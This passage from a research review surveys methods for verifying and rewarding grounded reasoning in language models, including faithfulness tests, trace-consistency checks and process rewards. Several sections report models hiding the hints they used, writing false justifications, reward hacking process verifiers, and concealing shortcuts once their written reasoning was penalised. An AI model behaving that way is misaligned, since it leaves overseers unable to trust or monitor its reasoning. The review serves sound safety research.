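| Replacing a premise | Puzzle with seven premises, all three kinds of edit | 22 model calls |
| Removing cited passages | Trace with four steps, one removal method | 8 verifier calls |
| Removing cited passages | Trace with four steps, four removal methods | 20 verifier calls |
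| Editing the data | One question, four versions, three repeats | 12 agent runs per model |

An agent run takes far more computation than a single call. Zhang and Li's study took 2,944 runs, with an average of more than five tool calls each. The edits also took expert work, since the researchers built and checked each one by hand. Only 22 of BAISBench's 193 questions could be settled by a single statistic from the data, and the researchers dropped four of these because the original data didn't support the official answer. Because the tests take so much computation and labor, they are better suited to evaluating a model before use than to checking every answer it gives.

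### When the trace and the evidence disagree

Evidence can also change after a model has written its trace. An engineer might correct the outage log, or a search might return a newer document. The old trace then contradicts the current evidence, so the final answer can agree with only one of them.

In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) took questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue and edited the supporting passages to give a different answer, for example by changing Jimmy Fallon's birthplace. A model wrote a reasoning trace from one version of the passages, then had to answer the question using the other version. They gave the model the old trace in two ways. In *continuation*, the prompt placed the trace inside the model's own reasoning, closed the reasoning and asked for the answer. In a *separate call*, the model received a new request containing the question,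 the old trace and then the current passages.

| Model | Questions | Followed the evidence: continuation | Followed the evidence: separate call |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 78.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | MuSiQue | 11.8% | 62.1% |
| Gemma4-E4B | HotpotQA | 13.6% | 74.2% |
| Gemma4-E4B | MuSiQue | 9.5% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | HotpotQA | 14.1% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | MuSiQue | 10.7% | 40.7% |

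The order of the text explains much of the gap. When the separate call put the evidence before the trace, as continuation does, the gap shrank by 60–91% for Gemma and Qwen. Order mattered less for gpt-oss-20b.

Deleting the trace would not have revealed any of this. When the trace and the evidence agreed, deletion reduced accuracy in both set-ups, by amounts that never differed by more than 4.7 percentage points. A deletion test shows that a trace helps the model answer, but not whether the model would follow the trace when the evidence contradicts it.

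Telling the model to check its trace didn't help either. When told to compare the trace with the evidence and follow the evidence if they disagreed, Qwen3-14B followed the evidence in 12.9% of HotpotQA conflicts, slightly less often than without the instruction. When Li and colleagues let it reason again and presented the old trace as notes that might be wrong, it followed the evidence in 86.6% of conflicts. This roughly doubled the generated text, from 77 to 145 tokens per answer. The three models are fairly small and the conflicts were artificial, so larger models working with naturally updated evidence may behave differently.

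A system that fetches more evidence after checking a trace should check the trace again before answering. A support check against the new evidence could find a contradiction, but the model may need to write new reasoning to correct it.

Models can often recover from a bad reasoning trace if they are free to continue reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted wrong steps, false facts and unrelated text into the traces of nine models, using problems that all nine had solved. The models usually still reached the right answer, though inserted noise could more than triple the length of a trace. So if an answer stays the same after someone alters the trace, the model may not have used the altered step, or it may have used the step and later corrected the error.

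### Dependence and process faithfulness

A test can show that an answer depends on some evidence without showing that the trace describes that dependence accurately. In 2025, Anthropic tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a Stanford professor had indicated answer A. When a hint changed the model's answer, the researchers checked whether the trace mentioned the hint. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

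Anthropic also trained models in settings that rewarded wrong answers matching a hint. The models learned to use the hints in more than 99% of cases, but in most settings they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. They often wrote false justifications for the wrong answer. A support check might catch such a justification if it conflicted with the evidence, but it would not show that the model had used a hint.

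These experiments used artificial hints and two models that newer ones have since replaced. Anthropic also noted that the questions were easy enough to answer without written reasoning, and that harder tasks might force a model to write out its real reasoning. That now looks less likely, because the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, so no check of the text can examine it.

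## Why fluent but wrong reasoning passes

A verifier can accept a wrong argument even when the model writes out its reasoning. Sometimes the verifier misses errors in the steps. The direct judges that Kohli and colleagues tested, for example, accepted nearly every clinical step. But a verifier can also judge every step correctly and still pass a bad trace, because the fault lies outside the steps.

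### Sound steps, wrong answer

Qwen3-8B was asked which of two films, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*, had the director who was born first. Its trace correctly cites evidence that Nicole Holofcener, who directed *Please Give*, was born in 1960 and that Norman Jewison, who directed *Moonstruck*, was born in 1926. It concludes that Jewison was born first. The model then answers *Please Give*, even though every step in the trace has support. Further evidence would not help.

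Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, call this failure the *local-global gap*. A response falls into the gap if it has local soundness but lacks global sufficiency, which has two parts:

- **Alignment:** the trace pursues what the question asks for.
- **Closure:** the claims in the trace, taken as true, establish the submitted answer.

The outage trace has alignment and closure, since it addresses the question and step 4 states the answer. It fails only on local soundness, at step 3. The shortened version, which answers "yes" straight after step 2, has sound steps but lacks closure.

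Chu and colleagues measured how common the gap is by having three models answer 866 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and HotpotQA. Screeners had removed a third of the initial 1,300 questions because the evidence didn't lead to a single answer that matched the benchmark's. Two annotators labelled each of the 2,598 responses. They disagreed on about a third of the responses, and another person settled those disagreements.

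| | Globally sufficient | Globally insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Locally sound | 1,914 | 145 |
| Locally unsound | 371 | 168 |

The 145 responses in the gap make up 46.3% of all insufficient responses, and 132 of them gave a wrong answer. In 69, the trace established the right answer but the model submitted another, as in the film example. In another 51, the model pursued the wrong target, and in the remaining 25 it stopped before reaching a conclusion.

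Chu and colleagues tested three standard checkers that compare a response with the evidence. RAGAS and VeriScore calculate the share of claims that the evidence supports, and AlignScore rates each step against its best-matching passage. They also tested two judges without access to the evidence. The alignment judge reads the question and the trace, and the closure judge tests whether the trace establishes the submitted answer. The table shows the share of faulty responses each method caught at a threshold that kept at least 95% of reliable traces.

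| Checker | All gap cases | Wrong target | Different answer submitted | Stopped short | Locally unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS | 11.0% | 9.8% | 8.7% | 20.0% | 40.8% |
| VeriScore | 9.7% | 11.8% | 10.1% | 4.0% | 39.5% |
| AlignScore | 6.2% | 3.9% | 10.1% | 0.0% | 10.9% |
| Alignment judge | 42.1% | 66.7% | 17.4% | 60.0% | 51.8% |
| Closure judge | 42.8% | 13.7% | 56.5% | 64.0% | 13.7% |

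RAGAS, the best of the standard checkers, caught about 16 of the 145 gap cases. Flagging responses at random would have caught about seven. RAGAS and VeriScore receive the submitted answer but count it as one claim among many. In the film example, one unsupported claim out of six would lower the score only to 0.83, compared with an average of 0.92 for reliable traces on RAGAS.

The alignment judge caught more of the locally unsound traces than RAGAS did, even though it was given no evidence. It flagged about 279 of the 539, although only 139 of them had lost the target, so it must respond to something besides alignment. It may be flagging traces in which the model gives up, since 27% of the unsound steps were false claims that the evidence was insufficient.

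Each of the new judges still misses more than half of the gap cases. Running both would catch more, but could raise the false-alarm rate to 10%. For cases like the film example, a developer could hide the submitted answer, have another model answer from the trace alone, and compare the two answers.

The finding that 7% of sound traces fell into the gap does not give a rate for today's reasoning models, because all three models tested were fairly small and the two Qwen models ran with their thinking modes switched off. Larger models seem to fall into the gap less often. When GPT-5.6 Sol relabelled the responses, it put 11.0% of Qwen3-8B's MuSiQue answers in the gap and 5.9% of Qwen3-32B's. Chu and colleagues also developed a training method, E-Closure, to reduce such failures.

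### Coherent steps from a false premise

A trace can also reach a false conclusion by reasoning correctly from a false premise. Mishra (2026), in *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG*, gives a short formal argument for why step-by-step checks miss this. In the systems Mishra studies, an agent retrieves documents and reasons in stages, and the output of each stage becomes the input of the next. Suppose stage i produces output c(i), which contains an error, and the next output follows from it. A checker that compares only neighbouring stages accepts the new output if

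P(c(i+1) | c(i)) > τ

where P is the probability that the earlier output entails the later one, and τ is the checker's threshold. Because the later output does follow from the earlier one, it passes. A check for internal consistency fails for the same reason, since nothing in the chain conflicts with anything else.

The proof's result is nearly true by definition, because the proof assumes that the later steps are coherent and that the checker looks only at neighbouring stages. A checker that traces support back to the evidence can still catch a premise the model invented, such as step 3 of the outage trace. Mishra's system compares every stage with the retrieved evidence, and also with a summary of the top three documents in case the top one is wrong. Mishra reports that it detects 89.4% of cascading errors, with false alarms in 5.3% of cases. The summary would not help if all three documents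 repeated the same mistake.

Sometimes the false premise is in the question. A manager might ask a model to write a report explaining how the update caused the outage, instead of asking whether it did. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested this with about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge, each worded in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations.

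Turning on reasoning raised the overall accuracy of six models by only 2–11 percentage points. The models still failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims, and 37–70% of those worded most insistently. They also gave fewer neutral answers, so their mistakes sounded more certain.

Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen3 32B had supported a false claim. The reasoning expressed uncertainty in 57% of them. In 82% of those, the model made small factual errors while gathering support, and later steps built on the errors to reach a confident conclusion. In 43% of cases, the model left out contrary evidence, chose only favourable facts or misrepresented them. Both models date from 2025, so the rates may be lower for newer models.

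Even when a verifier detects an error, it may flag the wrong step. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that the first visible inconsistency can come well after the mistake that caused it. Correcting only that step would leave the original mistake in place.

Checking the early steps first is sensible, though the evidence that they are especially error-prone is weaker than it looks. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) links errors in the records of research agents when a later one appears to build on an earlier one. In Google's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the source errors came in the first third of the run. But the source always comes first, and if two linked errors fell at random points, the earlier one would land in the first third about as often:

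1 − (2/3)² ≈ 0.56

Asking a model to check its own work is unreliable. The survey *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) describes graph-colouring puzzles in which models may invent a connection and then reason coherently from the wrong graph. According to the survey, a self-check can repeat the same false premise, but independent evidence can stop the model from reusing it. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) found about 2.1 times as much reflection in hallucinated traces as in a control group, and concluded that reflection reinforced the false claims. Difficult questions might cause both the hallucinations and the extra reflection, but the reflection evidently didn't remove the errors.

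For the outage, the installation record on each server might serve as independent evidence. A verifier would find E3 if it extracted the claim "the update caused the outage" from the manager's request and searched for evidence against it, rather than treating the request as given.

### Contradictions between traces

Two reasoning traces can each look reasonable and still contradict each other. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". The models sometimes produced plausible arguments for answering "yes" to both questions, or "no" to both.

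In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no, because India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina is in the Southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no again, on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. It answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 runs and to the second in 126 of 200.

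Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair only if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the error matched a general leaning towards yes or no on that type of question. GPT-4o mini had the highest rate, at 13.5% of pairs, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.4%. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget had 0.04%, or two pairs. Newer models have replaced all of these. The lowest rates are not very informative, because the researchers estimate that about 2% of the pairs were still ambiguous.

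A verifier would catch some of these contradictions more easily than others. In the typical model, 52% of the contradictory pairs differed only in their facts, such as two release dates for the same film. A verifier with the right document would catch the false date. In another 18%, the model kept its facts but changed its standard of argument, as with the river. Documents giving both latitudes would not contradict the facts in either version, so the verifier would also have to recognise that the second argument is poor.

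Asking the reversed question reveals the problem at the cost of another run, but many questions have no exact reverse. Sampling several answers to the same question and taking the most common one is not enough. If each trace has a 63% chance of giving the wrong answer about the salt flat, the majority of three independent traces will be wrong even more often:

0.63³ + 3 × 0.63² × 0.37 ≈ 0.69

Comparing the steps makes better use of the samples. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Answer Voting*, describe a method called DDRG that does this with graphs:

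1. The model answers the question three times. The most common answer becomes the default, and the earliest answer wins a tie.
2. The model turns each trace into a graph whose nodes quote claims from the trace.
3. It lines up claims about the same fact or quantity. Up to three conflicts go to a larger model, which works out the disputed fact without being told the candidate answers or the result of the vote.
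4. If the larger model refutes a claim behind the default answer and supports one from a trace with a different answer, the original model writes one new answer. Otherwise, the default stands.

In one problem, 30 bees leave a hive, 15 return, 60 more leave, and then all the bees still outside return. How many return at the end? The three traces ended in 90, 15 and 75, so the tie-break selected 90. That trace left out the 15 bees already back, but it would have passed an arithmetic check because it added 30 and 60 correctly. Another trace contained (30 − 15) + 60 = 75, and the conflict between the two claims led to the correct answer, 75.

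The gains over voting were small. Across five benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 72.09% to 72.74% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 66.17% to 66.58% for Llama 3.1 8B. With Qwen, the method corrected 63 wrong answers but made 29 right ones wrong. In one of those 29 cases, two of the three traces had correctly labeled a statement false, but the larger model failed to detect the contradiction and the answer changed to "uncertain".

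The graphs may contribute little. On a sample of 160 questions, the full method got 118 right, a version without graphs got 117, and voting got 116. The larger model has 30 billion parameters, about four times as many as the models it corrects, so it may account for much of the improvement.

Comparing traces also can't reveal an error they all share. Voting with Qwen gave 1,306 wrong answers, and Liu and colleagues' figures imply that about 561 of these were unanimous across all three traces. DDRG leaves unanimous answers unchanged. It fixed 60 of the 442 errors where one of the traces had the right answer, but only 3 of the 864 where none did.

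A method that favours common steps could even make a shared error harder to correct. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) describes a consensus graph that keeps steps found in many traces and filters out rare ones. This removes one-off mistakes, but it might also remove the only useful step if nine out of ten outage traces had the update as the cause and only one included the voltage drop.

### Detectors that respond to other cues

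A detector can score well on reasoning traces without assessing the reasoning. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two edits that leave the reasoning unchanged. FORCE replaces each response's final answer with the correct one, in a standard format. REMOVE deletes the steps that announce the answer. The responses keep their original labels, so the detector must still separate those that were originally right from those that were wrong.

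The study tested eight detectors on responses from five models to four benchmarks, with ten sampled traces per question. The table gives selected results as AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random wrong response as more suspect than a random right one (50% for guessing).

| Detector | What it measures | Benchmark and model | FORCE | REMOVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSN | Agreement in meaning across samples | MATH-500, GPT-OSS-120B | 50.0% | 77.4% |
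| RACE | Consistency of reasoning and answers | Object tracking, Gemma 3 27B | 76.2% | 54.7% |
| RACE | Consistency of reasoning and answers | GPQA, Gemma 3 27B | 24.3% | 59.0% |
| NCS | Similarity of sentence embeddings | MATH-500, Gemma 3 27B | 69.1% | 69.5% |
| TRACT | Wording and step length | GPQA, Gemma 3 27B | 73.9% | 73.9% |

NSN fell to chance under FORCE for every model and benchmark. This is unsurprising, because NSN relies on agreement between answers and FORCE makes all the answers the same. The results for RACE are more worrying, because it was designed to assess reasoning. It scored 24.3% on GPQA, so it usually ranked the responses backwards.

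Giving a flawed trace the correct answer creates a mismatch between the two, and a closure check like RACE should respond to it. This mismatch should make originally wrong responses easier to spot, which would raise RACE's score, so it doesn't work as a defence of a lower score.

TRACT, which Zollicoffer and colleagues designed, had the highest score under FORCE in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. It checks for growing use of hedging words, frequent questions, irregular step lengths and differences in vocabulary between samples. Its stability is partly by design, because it discards the answer announcements before calculating anything. Its scores range from 45% to 84%.

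These cues can indicate that a model is having trouble, but they don't show whether a step follows from its premises. If ten traces each named the update as the cause in four short sentences without hedging, TRACT would find little wrong with them. Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge that a detector that checks the logic must pass their tests, but that passing doesn't prove it checks the logic. All four benchmarks also have fixed correct answers, so the tests would need changes for open-ended work.

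Developers could use the same edits on a step verifier. If replacing only the final answer in the outage trace changed the verifier's verdicts on steps 1 to 3, it would be using the answer to judge the steps. A simple precaution is to hide the answer until the verifier has scored the steps. Chu and colleagues did this with their human annotators, who judged the steps first, then saw the submitted answer, and saw the correct answer last.

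### Right answers with bad reasoning

A correct answer can make people less likely to examine the reasoning behind it. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for 15% of 80. The model multiplies 80 by 0.2 instead of 0.15, writes that the result is 12, and answers 12. The answer is right, but 80 × 0.2 is 16. A calculator check would catch this error, which a check of the final answer would miss.

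Advani collected 10,734 traces from three small models on science questions (ARC), grade-school maths problems (GSM8K) and HotpotQA. The table shows the share of correct answers whose reasoning counted as flawed.

| Task | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 45.8% | 47.0% | 61.4% |
| GSM8K | 44.3% | 59.2% | 62.7% |
| HotpotQA | 60.5% | 59.4% | 83.8% |
| Average | 50.2% | 55.2% | 69.3% |

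These rates depend heavily on how Advani defined a flaw. Three LLM judges gave each step 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if it was partly flawed and 0 if it was wrong. A trace counted as flawed if its average was below 0.8. One wrong step is therefore enough to make a four-step trace flawed (0.75) but not a six-step trace (0.83). A four-step trace with two partly flawed steps also scores 0.75, so the paper's phrase "fundamentally flawed" is too strong for some of these traces.

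The three judges agreed moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.657 on 500 steps. All three were language models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash), so the kappa doesn't measure how often they were right.

Advani's rates seem too high. On grade-school maths they are 44–63%, while the comparable figure from Zheng and colleagues' expert checks was 3.5%. Different models wrote the solutions, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of more than tenfold. Much of the gap probably comes from how flaws were defined and from the judges' own errors.

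Newer evidence also shows flawed reasoning behind correct answers, though less of it. *Reasoning Jury* used a panel of four open-weight models to look for defects in 1,920 traces from Nemotron 3 Super on the 2026 AIME. The panel reported an average of 0.99 defects per trace with a correct answer, of which 0.17 were fatal to the argument. For wrong answers, the averages were 4.86 and 2.31. The panel found at least a minor defect in 505 of the 1,536 traces with correct answers (about a third) and in 372 of the 384 with wrong answers. People have not checked these verdicts, so some of the defects may be false alarms.

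In one of the most serious recurring defects, the model reasoned at length from a false premise and never corrected it. The panel rated nearly all such steps fatal.

In Advani's tests, supplying relevant documents improved the reasoning on HotpotQA and GSM8K but made almost no difference on ARC. The documents came from the benchmarks' own correct sources, so an ordinary search would probably help less. Asking the models to criticise their own work usually made their reasoning worse. Advani trained a small classifier to predict which traces the LLM judges would mark as flawed. It is about 100 times faster and has an F1 of 0.86, but it learned from the judges' labels, so it will tend to repeat their mistakes.

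### What better checkers can and cannot fix

A better checker could catch many of these failures from the text alone. Anyone who reads the film trace can see that the answer is wrong. Models can also detect some faults in reasoning they wrote themselves. Arcuschin and colleagues describe a trace in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every n for which an equation has whole-number solutions. It tried one example for n = 2, then ruled out every n above 1, citing a "careful examination of the constraints". Its final answer was correct. When the researchers showed the model that step in a new chat and asked whether it was invalid, it answered yes.

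Better instructions can help models catch many more errors. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), models looked for errors in reasoning about images, and omissions were the hardest to find. Models caught 31% of omissions with a generic prompt and 79% with a prompt that listed the types of error. With both prompts, they raised false alarms on 20% of sound reasoning chains. With a prompt aimed specifically at omissions, they caught 90% but flagged half of the sound chains. Balanced F1 was about 0.45 with the generic prompt, 0.79 with the list of error types, and 0.64 with the omissions prompt.

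Checking more than once also helps. In *Reasoning Jury*, three copies of gpt-oss-120b reviewed the same solutions in Hard2Verify and then debated the errors they had found. The debate reached a balanced F1 of 82.3, compared with 69.3 for the best single copy and 73.7 for Claude Opus 4.6 working alone. It cost $12.35 for 200 solutions, against $79.13 for Opus. Most of the gain came from pooling errors that some copies had found and others had missed. A majority vote did much worse, because the copies often flagged different steps.

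Some errors that every trace shares can also be fixed. When all three of Qwen's traces got a maths problem wrong, the question still contained everything needed to solve it, so a stronger model could find the right answer.

No improvement of this kind can reveal whether a premise is true when the text doesn't settle it. Suppose two companies have identical logs that date an update to 10 March. The date is correct at one company, but at the other a technician mistyped it, and the update really went in on 12 March, two minutes before the outage. If a model writes the same trace for both companies, a verifier that reads only the question, the trace and the logs must give both traces the same score, as with Zhang and Li's two imagined models. A predictor that sees only the shape of the reasoning has even less information.

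Telling the two cases apart requires a source outside the evidence set, such as the installation time stored on the server. That source could also be wrong, but it is unlikely to contain the same typo unless someone copied it from the log.

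## Training models on grounding scores

Developers can also use a verifier's score to train the model that writes the traces, usually through *reinforcement learning*. The model answers many questions, a program gives each response a number called a *reward*, and training makes responses like the high-reward ones more likely. Standard training for reasoning models rewards only the final answer, and a grounding score adds a reward for the steps.

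### From score to reward

In their training experiment for GRACE, Pham and colleagues add up three terms:

reward = format + answer score + share of steps judged faithful

The format term is 0 if the response contains steps and an answer, and −1 otherwise. The answer score, from 0 to 1, measures word overlap with the reference answer.

The outage trace would get 0.5 for the last term, because two of its four steps have support. Adding four sentences that restate the evidence would raise this to 6/8, or 0.75. Cutting steps 3 and 4 and answering "yes" right after step 2 would raise it to 1. Neither change adds support for the conclusion, so only the answer score would count against that conclusion.

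The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several responses to the same question:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose eight responses are all correct, and seven have a grounding score of 0.75 while one has a score of 1. The highest-scoring response gets an advantage of about 2.6 and the others about −0.4. The formula divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages would be almost the same if the highest score were only 0.76. Once a model usually answers a question correctly, small differences in the verifier's score can determine most of what it learns from that question.

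This makes the verifier's mistakes more important. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 10% of faulty traces, and a model writes 16 faulty traces for a hard question. If the verifier's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is

1 − 0.9^16 ≈ 0.81

Training then makes traces like the accepted one more common. The 10% error rate was measured on traces that no one had optimised against the verifier, so it no longer applies to what the model writes. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

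### What answer-only rewards leave out

The case for rewarding reasoning steps is that a model can reach a correct answer through a poor reasoning trace. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures to test whether rewarding only the answer improves reasoning traces.

*Causal importance of reasoning* (CIR) measures how much the model's answer depends on the written trace. The researchers cut the trace off after each token k and calculate p(k), the probability that the model then assigns to its eventual answer. For a trace of T tokens,

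CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p(k), p(T))

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A CIR near 0 means the model had effectively settled on its answer before it wrote the trace. But a low CIR isn't always a fault, because a trace that reaches its conclusion early and then checks it will also score lower than one that reaches it at the end.

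*Sufficiency of reasoning* (SR) measures whether the trace points to an answer by itself. The researchers delete the answer from the trace and have another model, GPT-4o mini, answer twice, once from the question and trace and once from the trace alone. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. SR doesn't measure grounding. The outage trace would probably score 1, because GPT-4o mini could conclude from it that the update was the cause, with or without the question.

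Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of exercises that programs can grade, with rewards based only on the final answer. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

Many of the tasks didn't need written reasoning. Where both measures ended below 0.15, a model trained to answer directly was about 5 points more accurate on average than one trained to reason first. Where either measure ended high, the reasoning model was 18 points more accurate. The falling scores therefore don't show that answer-only training damages reasoning the model needs, but they do mean a developer can't assume the trace explains the improved answers.

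On eight tasks where CIR and SR had both ended near zero, training on 64 traces from o3-mini before the reinforcement learning raised the final SR from below 0.1 to about 0.65. Adding CIR or SR to the reward also raised both measures, without example traces and at similar accuracy.

### The GRACE training experiment

Pham and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models on questions from GRACE's four source datasets, with and without a direct reward for faithful steps. A 4-billion-parameter verifier, trained on GRACE's labelled traces, supplied the reward. They then used a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, to measure the share of faithful steps.

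| Model | Training | Logic questions (F1) | Wikipedia questions (F1) | Faithful steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | None | 50.7 | 17.7 | 67.7% |
| 1.7B | Answer reward | 53.5 | 39.1 | 63.6% |
| 1.7B | Answer and grounding rewards | 56.0 | 40.1 | 74.6% |
| 4B | None | 69.5 | 49.1 | 77.3% |
| 4B | Answer reward | 70.2 | 53.8 | 77.7% |
| 4B | Answer and grounding rewards | 72.3 | 55.2 | 78.7% |

In the 1.7B model, the answer reward improved the answers but made the steps less faithful, and the grounding reward more than reversed that loss. In the 4B model, the answer reward did not make the steps less faithful, and the grounding reward raised faithfulness by only one point.

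The faithfulness figures are weaker evidence than they look, because Qwen3.5-27B was also one of the three judges that labelled the verifier's training data. If the verifier learned that judge's mistakes, a model that exploited them would get both a higher reward and a higher measured score. The answer scores don't have this problem, since they depend on reference answers. Adding the grounding reward to the answer reward raised them by 1.0–2.5 points, so the model was not simply giving up accuracy for better-looking steps.

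### Training on paired changes

E-Closure, the method Chu and colleagues developed to reduce the local-global gap, uses no reward from a verifier. It trains a model on pairs of cases in which one thing changes and part of the response should change with it. For the question about which film's director was born first, the pairs might be:

| Change | What should change with it |
|---|---|
| Evidence: Jewison was born in 1970, not 1926 | The first step that uses his birth year |
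| Question: which director was born last? | The trace |
| Trace: it now concludes that Holofcener was born first | The submitted answer |

For each pair, training compares the average log-probability per token of the fitting output with that of the other version, and pushes the difference towards at least 0.5. At a difference of 0.5, tokens in the fitting output are on average about 1.65 times as likely as those in the other version. The preference must hold in both directions, so the model can't satisfy the objective by always favouring one output.

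The table averages results over three models and three sets of multi-step questions. A trace counts as reliable if it has both local soundness and global sufficiency.

| Training | Correct answers | Reliable traces | Local-global gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 70.0% | 5.4% |
| Copying good responses | 87.8% | 81.9% | 10.7% |
| Copying good responses, including altered cases | 88.7% | 83.1% | 10.4% |
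| Paired changes, scored on whole responses | 90.5% | 81.2% | 11.6% |
| E-Closure | 92.8% | 89.0% | 6.2% |

Ordinary training on good responses roughly doubled the share of traces that had sound steps but lacked a link to the question or answer. E-Closure avoided most of that increase, but the share was still slightly higher than in the untrained models.

GPT-5.6 Sol helped build the training pairs and also judged the results, so the trained models may have learned some of its preferences. To guard against this, Chu and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels and had people audit the responses to 90 questions.

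The method could also worsen a problem that Li, Shi and Li found, in which models follow an old trace after the evidence has changed. When a training pair changes the trace, the evidence stays the same, so the model learns to keep its answer consistent with the trace even when the trace contradicts the evidence. The model preferred the altered trace's answer in every pair tested.

### Rewards from fixed checks

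A program that applies exact rules isn't swayed by persuasive writing, as a language model can be. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such programs in *verifiable process supervision* (VPS), mainly for chess. A model first learns from synthetic traces to write its analysis in a fixed format. For each candidate move, the analysis includes what the move captures, whether it gives check, how play might continue and how likely the player is to win. A program then compares these claims with the rules of chess and with values from Stockfish, a strong chess engine. As training proceeds, more weight goes to the types of claim the model still gets wrong most often.

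The table compares VPS with an answer-only reward on chess and on the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K. The last column shows how often the final answer agrees with the model's own analysis.

| Task and model | Training | Correct answers | Answer agrees with analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Qwen3-8B | Copying only | 21.2% | 96.1% |
| Chess, Qwen3-8B | Copying, then answer reward | 53.4% | 72.1% |
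| Chess, Qwen3-8B | VPS | 53.6% | 97.8% |
| Chess, distilled Llama 8B | Copying only | 21.5% | 97.8% |
| Chess, distilled Llama 8B | Copying, then answer reward | 54.1% | 31.2% |
| Chess, distilled Llama 8B | VPS | 54.5% | 98.5% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B | Copying only | 44.6% | 82.1% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B | Copying, then answer reward | 76.0% | 62.1% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B | VPS | 76.3% | 88.9% |

With the answer reward alone, the Llama model usually chose a different move from the one rated highest in its own analysis. VPS restored agreement between analysis and move without reducing accuracy. On GSM8K, it also raised the share of correct arithmetic claims from 65.8% with the answer reward to 90.5%.

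The program checks only what the format anticipates. On GSM8K it recalculates sums, so it would accept a step like the one in Puduppully and colleagues' manatee problem, where the arithmetic is right but one of the quantities is wrong. In chess, an engine also supplies a reference value for nearly every claim. For the outage trace, a program could check both dates and the gap between them, but it would have no reference for how long software faults take to appear.

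*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to supply rewards for questions whose answer is true, false or unknown. The model writes three arguments, one for each answer. The arguments for "true" and "false" each include a formal proof, and the result of Lean's check affects only the reward for that argument. The argument for "unknown", which is the best answer to the outage question, has no proof for Lean to check. Lean also can't check whether the prose beside a valid proof makes sense, or whether the formal statement matches the question.

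The results show better answers, but they don't measure whether the traces improved. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy was 90.0% before training, 92.7% with an answer reward and 93.7% with the separate rewards for each argument. Letting the model repair rejected proofs when answering brought the full system to 96.5%.

A control run with random rewards reached 91.9% accuracy, improving about 70% as much as the run with the answer reward. A rise in accuracy after training is therefore poor evidence that the reward contained useful information. The separate rewards did have an effect, however, because accuracy fell to 72.8% when Chen and colleagues swapped the rewards for "true" and "false".

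### When reward and reasoning part

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Under Attack* that models trained only on an open process reward model's score reached rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%.

Training can also change what a model writes without improving what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small run, not part of any production model, in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut-taking penalty to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

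Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61% during training. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reward did not depend on the written reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the fall.

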